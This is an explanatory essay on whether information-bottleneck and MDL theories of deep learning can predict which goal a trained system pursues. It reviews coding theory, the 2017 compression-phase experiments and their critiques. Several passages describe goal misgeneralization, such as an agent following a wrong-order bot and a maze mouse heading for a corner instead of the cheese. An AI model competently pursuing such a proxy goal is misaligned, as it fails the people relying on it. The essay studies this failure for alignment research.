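# Do compression theories of deep learning predict how trained goals generalize?

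## Three meanings of compression and what it takes to predict a goal

Compression theories of deep learning are explanations of why neural networks do well on data they weren't trained on. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error on a set of examples. Many networks have enough weights to memorize those examples, yet they usually do well on new ones too, which is called generalization. According to compression theories, networks generalize because training compresses something. Anything that allows a shorter description of the examples must be a regularity in them, and regularities tend to hold in new examples.

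The two main families of compression theory are the information bottleneck and minimum description length (MDL). The information bottleneck is the principle of keeping as little as possible about the input while keeping what predicts the output. MDL is the principle of choosing the model that minimizes the total length of the model and the data encoded with its help. Both developed around ordinary generalization. It is much less clear whether anyone can use them to predict which goal a trained system will pursue when the intended goal and another goal fit the training equally well.

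### Bits, codes and programs

All of these theories measure code lengths in bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives a small code for four symbols: 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 10, 3 becomes 110 and 4 becomes 111. No codeword is the start of another, so a receiver can read 0111100 from left to right and recover 1421 without separators. This limits the number of short codewords, because once 0 stands for the first symbol, every other codeword has to begin with a 1. It is therefore best to give the short codewords to common symbols. Under the best code, an event of probability $p$ has a code length of $-\log_2 p$ bits. If the four symbols have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the formula gives 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which are the lengths of the codewords above.

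Entropy is the average code length under the best code. For those four symbols it is 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that gives every symbol the same length. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads four times in five has 0.72 bits because its tosses are easier to predict.

The mutual information between two variables, written $I(X;T)$, is the number of bits by which the entropy of one falls once you know the other. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. If you learn whether the roll was even or odd, three faces remain possible and the entropy falls to 1.58 bits, so the roll and its parity have 1 bit of mutual information.

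Entropy and mutual information describe random sources, whereas the Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and its shortest program is roughly 7,200 bits long if the sequence has no other pattern.

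Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks. No program can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. The choice of language changes it by at most a constant, because a translator from Java to LISP can turn a short Java program into a LISP program that is longer by at most a fixed amount. The constant hardly matters for long data, but Grünwald warns that for small samples, which hypothesis is shortest may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. Likewise, if the shortest descriptions of two goals differ by a few dozen bits, a change of language can reverse their order.

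### What a network may compress

The word "compression" covers three different things in this literature, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

A network can compress its input. As an image or a sentence passes through, each layer computes a set of numbers called activations. A layer that discards what the task does not need has low mutual information with the input. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) describes a small network trained to report one of two directions from inputs that also carried one of two colours. After training, the last layer held 1 bit of usable information (roughly, what a decoder can extract) about the direction, which is the maximum, and none about the colour. Larger networks are harder to measure. In *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019)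 point out that a trained network is a deterministic map, so the standard formula for mutual information can give an infinite value.

A network can also compress data by predicting them. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works with a method called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each symbol, it keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to the probability that the model gave to the symbol that actually came. In the paper's example, the text is AIXI. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, so the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36. To send the text, the encoder sends a number inside the final interval, and a narrower interval requires a number with more bits. The final width is the product of all the probabilities,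 so the message length is approximately the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over the symbols. Up to the choice of units, that sum is also the loss that developers minimize when they train a language model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) likewise states that how well current models compress depends almost entirely on how well they predict. In this sense, it is true by definition that language models compress.

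Last, the network itself can have a short description, because many of its weights hardly matter and don't need to be recorded at full precision. Achille and colleagues measure the information in a weight by how much the loss rises when they disturb it. The more it rises, the more digits the weight needs. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, note that two networks can reach the same loss even if one memorizes the training data with a large fraction of its weights and the other uses a general solution that needs few. They suggest that a measure able to separate the two would help predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and much of the interest in compression for AI safety rests on that hope.

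A real system can compress in one of these three senses and not in another. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size. The standard program gzip reduced them to 32.3%. But a receiver needs the model to decode the file, and at two bytes per weight the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it brings the total to 14,008% of the original size, so the model compresses the data very well but takes far more space to describe than the data itself. That total depends on how much text is compressed and how the model is counted. One gigabyte is far too little text for the savings to offset the size of such a model, and in a prequential code the receiver trains the same model while decoding, so the sender never transmits the weights.

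Good generalization evidently does not require hidden layers to lose information about the input. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) presents a network in which every layer before the final classification step is reversible. Running the network backwards from those layers recovers the image, so it discards nothing until that final step. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes of photograph, its error rate was 24.7%, the same as that of an ordinary network of similar depth. It needed 181 million weights, compared with the ordinary network's 26 million, but a reversible version with 29 million still had an error rate of only 26.7%.

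The opposite combination is easy to build, for example as a network that gives the same answer to every input. It discards its whole input, takes almost no bits to describe, and predicts nothing. The senses are linked in at least one way, since Achille and colleagues prove that limiting the information in the weights also limits a form of information in the activations. They could not prove the converse, so a finding about activations cannot substitute for one about weights.

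### Fresh samples and unfamiliar situations

"Generalization" also has two meanings. Researchers usually test a trained network on data held back at random, which measures its performance on new samples of the same kind. Generalization can also mean performance out of distribution, on kinds of input that were absent from training, which the best-known guarantees do not cover. The bound that Achille and colleagues start from relates test error to training loss and description length, and it assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.

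In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records with small arbitrary changes, such as a different random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other random choices in training). The retrained systems scored about the same on held-out data but diverged on stress tests built to probe unfamiliar conditions. If the training data had simply been misleading, all the copies should have shown the same defect. Because they differed, the data must not have determined their behaviour in those conditions, and something else did. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as true by definition, because training minimizes error on the training distribution and so leaves behaviour elsewhere unspecified.

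*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a toy example of the same thing with only two possible outcomes. Classifiers trained on 200,000 strings of parentheses could learn to check either that the parentheses nest properly or only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The string "())(" has equal numbers of each but doesn't nest properly. On a test made of such strings, a model that checks nesting scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%.

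A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution to another that fits the training data equally well. It may come from the architecture, the training algorithm or the way the inputs are laid out. When several solutions fit equally well, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to inductive bias and chance, for instance in the random initial weights.

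### Two goals that earn the same reward

Shah and colleagues studied cases where the open question is a goal. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert bot visited them in that order too. They then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order. The agent followed it, steering round the obstacles, and collected negative reward that it could observe the whole time. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal out of distribution even though the training reward was correct. This can do more harm than incompetence, because an agent that stood still would have scored about zero instead of collecting negative reward.

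*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had earlier described the failure in game-playing agents, including one that learned to reach a coin but ignored it once the coin was no longer in its usual place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, where developers reward the wrong thing. Neither diagnosis requires a claim about the system's internals. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal. Predicting a goal therefore means predicting which task a system will perform well when the candidate tasks conflict.

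The unintended candidate is usually a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner in training, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

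Suppose first that the cheese is always in the corner. A mouse that heads for the corner and a mouse that heads for the cheese can take the same steps and collect the same reward, and more training in those mazes will not favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) generalises this problem. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. It proves that if the two goals diverge badly elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce one that pursues the wrong goal there.

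The two goals do not have to tie exactly in training. Suppose 1% of the training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner, and reward runs from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner does perfectly in 99% of mazes and loses at most 1 point in each of the rest, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Real training stops short of the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever the share of situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that shortfall, the proxy-seeking policy counts as good enough.

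Both theorems show that the wrong goal is possible, but neither gives its probability. That depends on the inductive bias, about which Friedl and colleagues assume nothing and which Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out of their model. A compression theory could describe this bias by claiming that, among solutions with equal reward, training favours those that are shorter or keep less of the input. But MDL adds the length of the model to the length of the data given the model. When two goals fit the training data equally well, the data term is the same for both, so only the lengths of the goals can separate them. Grünwald stresses that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another. The prediction therefore depends entirely on the choice of code, which the theory must also supply.

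### Four grades of prediction

Claims that a theory accounts for some learned goal differ enormously in strength. They can be sorted into four grades.

1. A fit found after the fact. The mouse runs to the corner, and someone observes that a corner is simpler to describe than cheese. Had it run to the cheese, the same person could have said that one yellow object is simpler than a position in a maze. An account that would have covered either result has predicted neither.

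2. A measured correlation. Urdshals and colleagues provide a good example of the type. They estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of a trained network's complexity, for language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, and found that it tracks how much compression the models tolerate before their loss rises. No goals enter into it. The counterpart for goals would be a set of many trained agents in which some such measure goes along with the goal each agent pursues out of distribution.

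3. A prediction made before the result. The forecaster fixes the candidate goals, the measure and the code, computes the answer from the training set-up or the trained weights, and writes it down before anyone runs the telling test. Because chance plays a part, the forecast should be a frequency, such as "corner in eight training runs out of ten". With only two candidates a coin toss is right half the time, so a single hit counts for little.

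4. A prediction of that kind in a setting the theory was not fitted to. A researcher might settle on a measure of simplicity using mazes and then apply it, with nothing adjusted, to a language model after fine-tuning. This is the hardest grade to reach. It is also the one a developer needs, since nobody has yet seen how a new system behaves in the situations that would reveal its goal.

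## The information bottleneck and its claim of two training phases

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced the information bottleneck in *The information bottleneck method* as a way to define the relevant information in a signal. It was applied to neural networks only later. In speech, one of their examples, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who only wants the words can discard most of the recording, but identifying the speaker requires keeping other parts of it. The standard theory of lossy compression requires the user to specify in advance how bad each distortion is, which amounts to choosing the relevant features by hand. Tishby and colleagues instead chose a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's identity, and defined relevant information as what the signal provides about that variable.

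### The objective and the trade-off curve

Call the signal $X$, the second variable $Y$ and the compressed version of the signal $T$. The information bottleneck looks for the way of computing $T$ from $X$ that minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The objective penalizes $I(X;T)$, the number of bits that $T$ keeps about the input, and rewards $I(T;Y)$, the number of bits that $T$ provides about $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit about $Y$ counts relative to a bit about the input. At $\beta = 0$, bits about $Y$ count for nothing, so the best $T$ is the same for every input. As $\beta$ grows, the best $T$ keeps finer detail.

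Let $X$ be the die roll from earlier and $Y$ its parity. A representation that keeps the whole roll has 2.58 bits of information about $X$ and 1 bit about $Y$, while one that keeps only the parity has 1 bit about each. With $\beta = 2$, the objective is 0.58 for the whole roll, 0 for a constant and −1 for the parity, so the parity minimizes it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the constant has the lowest value, because the parity's bit about $X$ adds 1 to the objective and its bit about $Y$ subtracts only 0.5.

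Statisticians would call the parity a minimal sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient if it keeps everything that $X$ reveals about $Y$, which the whole roll also does. It is minimal if you can compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so that it carries nothing superfluous. In real data nearly every input may imply slightly different odds for $Y$, and a statistic that preserves all those differences may have to keep nearly all of $X$. The bottleneck relaxes the requirement by letting $T$ lose some relevant information and letting the mapping be random. In the optimal solution, the probability of sending an input $x$ to a compressed value $t$ is

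$$p(t|x) \propto p(t)\, e^{-\beta D[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)]}$$

Here $D$ is the extra code length from encoding $Y$ with its probabilities given $t$ instead of its true probabilities given $x$. Inputs are therefore grouped together when they imply similar probabilities for $Y$, however different they look.

The trade-off curve plots the maximum number of bits $T$ can provide about $Y$ for each number of bits it keeps about the input $X$. $T$ can't provide more bits about $Y$ than it keeps about $X$, or more than the entropy of $Y$. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, show that when every input has exactly one correct label, the curve follows the first limit diagonally up to a corner, then runs flat along the second. For the die, the representation that keeps only the parity is at this corner, with 1 bit on each axis. When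 the labels are noisy in a suitably smooth way, the curve bends gradually and each value of $\beta$ gives a different point on it.

### From signals to layers

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to neural networks by letting $T$ be all the activations of a hidden layer, taken together as one variable. Since a network computes each layer from the one before, information lost in one layer can't reappear in a later one. They proposed plotting each layer as a point on what became known as the information plane, with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. From input to output, the points can only move left and down.

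The paper contains no experiments, and the path it shows for a typical network is a hypothesis. Its argument for compression is based on an earlier result about finite samples. If $T$ takes $K$ values and $Y$ takes $|Y|$, an estimate of $I(T;Y)$ from $n$ examples can be too high by an amount on the order of $K|Y|/\sqrt{n}$. Tishby and Zaslavsky take $K$ to be about $2^{I(X;T)}$, so the possible error grows exponentially with the information a layer keeps about the input. They conclude that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", but the result doesn't establish this. An upper limit on the error guarantees that the error is small for a sufficiently compressed layer, but it doesn't show that an uncompressed layer will do badly. The reversible networks of Jacobsen and colleagues kept all the information in the image up to the final step and still classified about as well as an ordinary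 network.

### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, then measured the paths. They used a task small enough to compute mutual information by counting. Each input had 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, giving $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ equally likely patterns. The label depended only on properties that don't change when the sphere is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and every pattern in a group has the same probability of being labeled 1, so a network needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information to predict the label as well as possible. About half the labels were 1, and slight randomness in the labels reduced the mutual information between input and label to 0.99 bits.

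The networks had up to seven hidden layers, with 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Each hidden neuron passed its weighted input through tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out near −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. It added no penalty for large weights or complicated solutions.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured each layer by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recording which bin each neuron's activation fell into. A layer's state is the resulting list of bin numbers. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network and counted how often each state occurred with each pattern and label. A layer has 12 bits of information about the input if every pattern produces a different list, and 1 bit if half the patterns produce one list and half produce another. Because the count includes patterns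 held back from training, $I(T;Y)$ reflects performance on new examples. The network itself computes with the unrounded activations.

They repeated the procedure with 50 networks, each with its own random initial weights and random sample of training patterns, and averaged the networks' paths because the paths were so similar. With 85% of the patterns in the training set, the averaged paths went as follows.

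- Before training, the layers nearest the input lay towards the upper right of the plane, with most of the information about both input and label. The deeper layers had already lost much of the label information.
- Over the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), the layers moved up as they gained information about the label.
- From then until about epoch 9,000 they moved left. The deeper layers lost a lot of information about the input, while their label information mostly went on rising slowly. The 12-neuron first layer hardly moved.

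For most of the training time, therefore, the network was losing information about the input, after it had already learned to fit the labels fairly well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also computed the trade-off curve for the task and found that the trained layers lay on it or very close to it. Two years earlier, Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the best point that a finite sample allows. The theory now included the claim that ordinary training brings each layer to its own optimal bottleneck solution. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this claim as the theory's working assumption.

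When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained on only 5% of the patterns, or about 205, the same two phases appeared, but the deeper layers lost information about the labels during compression. They call this overfitting and attribute most of it to the compression phase, which simplified the layers by discarding relevant information.

### Three separate claims

The explanation of generalization that grew out of this experiment rests on three claims.

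1. Training has a fitting phase, in which layers gain information about the label, and then a compression phase, in which they lose information about the input.
2. Compression causes good generalization.
3. The noise in stochastic gradient descent causes the compression, by making the weights diffuse.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. A network might compress without generalizing better as a result, and compression might be useful even if something other than noise causes it. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested the claims separately in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and reported that none holds in general.

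The 2017 experiment supports the claim that training has two phases better than the claim that compression causes generalization. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby observed the two phases directly in small tanh networks, and found them again with a second artificial task that lacked the first task's rotational symmetry. For a standard set of handwritten digits, they examined only the training noise, not the layers' information. Their evidence that compression causes generalization is mostly that the two occurred together, and they did not occur together in the networks trained on 5% of the patterns.

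### How noise is supposed to compress

The argument for diffusion starts from the gradient, the vector the algorithm uses to update the weights. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared the average across batches with the spread. Early in training the average was much larger, so the weights moved steadily towards lower loss. Around epoch 350 the spread became larger than the average. By then the loss could fall little further and the average gradient was small, so the differences between batches moved the weights almost like particles in a random walk.

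The layers' paths turned left at about the same epoch. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reports that the two turning points moved together when he changed the batch size. This fits the theory, but both turning points could also result from the training loss levelling off.

A random walk spreads out, but here the gradient confines it to weights that keep the training error low. According to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, the weights approach the most random distribution compatible with low error, and this maximizes the uncertainty about the input given the layer. Because the entropy of the input is fixed, more uncertainty means a lower $I(X;T)$. The whole argument depends on the step from random weights to uncertainty about the input, which the 2017 paper asserts without a derivation.

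The thesis supplies one. It splits a layer's weights into their values at the end of the drift and the random displacement since then. The settled part carries a signal from one layer to the next, and the displacement adds noise to it. For a signal with Gaussian noise, each direction can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}\right)$$

bits. With signal power 15 times the noise that is 2 bits, and with 3 times the noise it is 1 bit. In directions that affect the loss, the gradient keeps the noise small and the information gets through. In the other directions the noise keeps growing and the limit sinks towards zero. A network would thus lose what is irrelevant to the label and keep the rest, without anyone having asked it to.

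Calling the displacement noise is questionable because the weights are fixed at any given moment, so what the displacement adds is computed from the previous layer and carries information about it. Shwartz-Ziv treats this addition as independent of the signal, based on a theorem about layers whose width grows to infinity, but the layers in the 2017 experiment had between 2 and 12 neurons. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the information, and a falling limit forces the information down only once it drops below the actual amount. In a network trained on handwritten digits, he found that the measured information and the limit fell together. For a larger image classifier with 32 layers, he could compute only the limit.

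The same mechanism could also explain why depth helps. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If compressing by 6 units in a single layer takes about $e^6 \approx 400$ steps, three layers that compress by 2 units each need only about $3e^2 \approx 22$. In the experiment, networks with one hidden layer still captured label information poorly after 10,000 epochs, while those with six had essentially all of it at the output within 400. Deeper networks have other advantages, so this result is weak evidence for diffusion.

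### The generalization bound

The thesis also contains a more explicit version of the argument from finite samples. For $m$ training examples, with probability $1-\delta$, the gap between training loss and expected loss on new examples satisfies

$$\text{gap}^2 \le \frac{2^{I(X;T)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}$$

The reasoning is that a layer with $I(X;T)$ bits about the input in effect sorts inputs into $2^{I(X;T)}$ groups, and the network must learn a prediction for each group. Losing one bit halves the number of groups, which has the same effect as doubling the training set. Going from 12 bits to 6 divides the main term by 64 and the permitted gap by about 8.

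The theorem assumes very high-dimensional inputs in which each part depends directly on only a few others. A more serious problem, which Shwartz-Ziv raises himself, is that the bound treats the grouping as fixed in advance, although a network learns it from the same examples. A network could learn groups that happen to suit its training set. He answers that the diffusion phase prevents this, so the claim that compression causes generalization depends on the claim about noise. The bound also limits only the generalization gap. A layer that maps every input to the same value has almost no gap but is useless, and the networks trained on 5% of the patterns had moved some way toward that state.

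### What the theory would predict out of distribution

Even if all three claims were true, the bound would apply only to new examples from the training distribution. According to Shwartz-Ziv, a drawback of the bottleneck is that its formulation does not relate to "prediction over unseen patterns" and assumes full knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The bottleneck still implies some predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

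One prediction is that a trained network should ignore features that did not help to predict the label in training, and ignore them more thoroughly the longer the diffusion phase lasts. If a network learns to steer a mouse through mazes with red or blue walls, and the colour never matters, its last layers should stop encoding the colour, and swapping red for blue should not change the mouse's route. This prediction does not extend to green walls, because the measured information covers only the colours that occurred in training. A layer can have no information about whether the walls are red or blue and still respond strangely to green.

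The theory also predicts that a network will keep a feature that was useful in training even if it is useless elsewhere. But it doesn't predict which of two equally useful features the network will keep. If the cheese was always in the corner, a layer that tracks the cheese and a layer that tracks the corner have the same information about both the input and the correct move, so they occupy the same point on the information plane. Compressing them further would not separate them.

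The theory also gives no basis for predicting that a network will learn the simpler rule. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out that when the label is a fixed function of the input, mutual information doesn't depend on how complicated that function is. Shuffling the inputs can turn a simple boundary into randomly scattered labels without changing the number of bits. They propose making the labels slightly random, especially near the boundary, so that the label probabilities reveal the boundary's shape. This is possible in an artificial task, but Kolchinsky and colleagues believe that in many if not most real classification problems each input has a single correct label. Random labels wouldn't help with the mouse anyway, because the cheese and the corner correspond to the same label probabilities in every training maze.

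## Tests of the compression phase, from small networks to language models

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and again found that the tanh layers gained information about the input and then lost it. They then changed the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its weighted input, from tanh to ReLU, which practitioners often prefer. ReLU outputs zero when the weighted input is negative and otherwise passes it on unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Both the tanh and ReLU networks did well on held-out patterns.

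The contrast also appeared in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, and with two other methods of estimating mutual information. Whether a network compressed seemed to depend on the shape of its activation function. Softsign, which levels off at both ends like tanh but more gradually, produced modest compression, while softplus, a smoothed ReLU, produced none.

### How binning can produce compression

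Saxe and colleagues attribute the difference to the binning. As an example, a single neuron multiplies its input by a weight and applies tanh. The input is −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, so its entropy is 3 bits. As in the 2017 experiment, the activation is sorted into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each about 0.067 wide. The table gives the measured information as the weight grows, both for this neuron and for a ReLU neuron with bins of the same width.

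| Weight | tanh activations for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Measured information, tanh | Measured information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.54, 0.66 | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.76, 0.96, 0.995, 0.999 | 1.81 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | all above 0.99 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With the smallest weight, all the positive inputs land in one bin and all the negative inputs in another, so the bin shows only an input's sign. At a weight of 0.2, every input has its own bin. At a weight of 3, the positive inputs all share the last bin, and the bin again shows only the sign. On the information plane, this neuron would move right and then left, as the layers did in 2017. The ReLU neuron outputs zero for all four negative inputs, but its positive activations move further apart as the weight grows, so the estimate never falls.

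Yet the tanh neuron has lost no information, and the true value is 3 bits in every row. At a weight of 3, for example, the inputs 3 and 4 give outputs of 0.99999997 and 0.9999999999. The next layer receives these two different numbers rather than their bins.

Weights in a tanh network do grow during training. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function and has to increase them to learn anything harder. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that activations in the last layers of their tanh network ended up at the two extremes. They also repeated the measurement with bins spaced evenly over each neuron's weighted input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near outputs of −1 and 1. With these bins, most layers no longer showed compression.

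### Why the true information does not fall

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why the mutual information $I(X;T)$ between the input $X$ and a tanh layer $T$ is either infinite or constant. If the input varies continuously, specifying it exactly takes infinitely many digits. A deterministic layer with a smooth activation function generally passes on infinitely many of them, so $I(X;T)$ is infinite.

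If the input instead comes from a finite list, such as the 4,096 patterns of the 2017 task, almost every setting of the weights makes any two patterns differ in every layer, though perhaps only slightly, because tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs. The activations then identify the pattern, and $I(X;T)$ is 12 bits before, during and after training. This is true even of a layer with two neurons, since two real numbers can encode any amount of detail. The changes plotted on the information plane in 2017 therefore can't have been changes in the mutual information itself.

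Computers round numbers, but very finely. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the machine's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest and deepest tanh layers lost any information, and only near the end.

Nothing in the network fixes how coarse the measurement should be, although a coarse measurement might still be useful because a difference in the tenth decimal place may be of no practical use to the network. In a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, halving the first weight and doubling the second leaves the output the same for every input, so the two versions generalize identically. But the hidden activation is now half as large, so any fixed amount of noise assumed for the measurement obscures more of it. If the signal power was 12 times the noise power, it falls to 3 times, and the measured information drops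 from 1.85 bits to 1 bit. Saxe and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to show that networks computing the same function can have very different measured information.

### Clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron. This made the noise part of the network, so the mutual information was finite and a property of the network itself. On handwritten digits, networks with a noise level of 0.05 averaged 50 validation errors, the same as networks without noise.

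In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, the information about the input rose and then fell. Plots of the activations showed that it fell because activations for inputs from the same class drew closer together during training, until the noise made them overlap. In the simplest case, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh neuron to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. As the weight grew, the neuron's outputs for those three inputs moved towards −1, and the information dipped each time one of them merged with another.

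They then showed that binned measurements in ordinary noise-free networks track the same clustering. So the 2017 experiment did detect a real change in how the layers' activations were arranged, but binning made it look like a loss of information.

This also weakens the rule that only functions like tanh compress. A version of the network with no activation function compressed when its activations formed clusters, and so did a tiny example with leaky ReLU, which doesn't level off at either end. Goldfeld and colleagues saw almost no compression with ordinary ReLU on the 2017 task, because some activations bunched at zero while others spread out without limit.

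By 2020 the literature was split. In *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) tabulated 20 sets of experiments, of which six observed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. The five included Shwartz-Ziv's own study with Alemi, on ensembles of infinitely wide networks. Geiger argues that many of these results do not really conflict, because the estimators measure different things even though the plots have the same axis labels. Most of the estimators respond to geometry, giving lower values when activations form tight clusters or when they all shrink relative to the bin width. An estimate can also miss clustering. In one of Goldfeld and colleagues' image classifiers, the layers had so many neurons that sorting each neuron's output into just two bins still gave nearly every one of 10,000 images its own pattern.

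Most of these difficulties don't arise in networks whose neurons have only a few possible outputs, but the results from those networks are also inconclusive. Geiger describes one set of experiments with two-valued neurons in which layers fitted and compressed at the same time rather than in separate phases. In another, with neurons that switched on and off at random, the researchers could compute the information exactly and saw no compression phase, even when the training objective rewarded compression.

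### The defence

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had answered Saxe and colleagues' paper while it was still under public review, in a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and they presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues then added the two further estimators and still saw no compression with ReLU. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Noshad and colleagues later tested the disputed ReLU example with their own estimator and saw both phases.

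If that example is right, compression can occur without saturation. But the example doesn't show that compression is general, or what compression does for the network. Geiger adds that Noshad and colleagues' estimator also begins by sorting activations into bins, so clustering could explain their result too.

The complaint about estimation had merit. Saxe and colleagues had binned ReLU activations using a single range for the whole network, up to the largest activation at any point in training. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) found that the largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs. With a single range, all the activations of a layer with small values may fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every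 bin contained the same number of distinct activation values.

With these adaptive bins, they trained 50 copies of a ReLU network on the 2017 task, each with different initial weights. Some copies compressed, some only gained information, and some did neither. In some, compression came before fitting. The average over all 50 showed no distinct phases. Networks with several other activation functions that do not level off at both ends, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average, though less than tanh networks. The experiment therefore supports the possibility of compression without saturation, but not a fixed sequence of fitting followed by compression. It also suggests that training doesn't always produce compression, since copies that differed only in their initial weights differed in whether they compressed.

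Lorenzen and colleagues removed the need for estimation altogether. They trained quantized networks, in which every activation is rounded to one of a limited set of values before the next layer receives it. The rounding resembles binning, but here the network computes with the rounded values, so counting them gives the exact information. The results supported both sides:

- The output layer had a fitting phase and a compression phase in every experiment.
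- With tanh, the last hidden layer compressed and the earlier hidden layers did not.
- With ReLU, no hidden layer compressed.
- More complex networks with many neurons per layer lost no information, even with coarse rounding.

This is the best evidence that the compression reported in 2017 was not merely an artifact of binning. It supports that observation for small tanh networks, though more narrowly than the original plots suggested. It also confirms Saxe and colleagues' main point that some networks fit the task without a compression phase in their hidden layers.

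### Training noise

None of this work supports the claim that noise in stochastic gradient descent causes compression. Saxe and colleagues tested that claim by training the same networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set, so it has no batch-to-batch noise. The tanh networks compressed about as strongly as before, and the ReLU networks still did not compress.

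The 2017 paper had also linked compression to the point in training when the gradient's variation between batches exceeds its average. Saxe and colleagues found that tanh, ReLU and linear networks all go through this transition, whether or not they compress. It happens simply because nearly every example pushes the small initial weights in the same direction early in training, while close to the minimum individual examples push in different directions and cancel on average.

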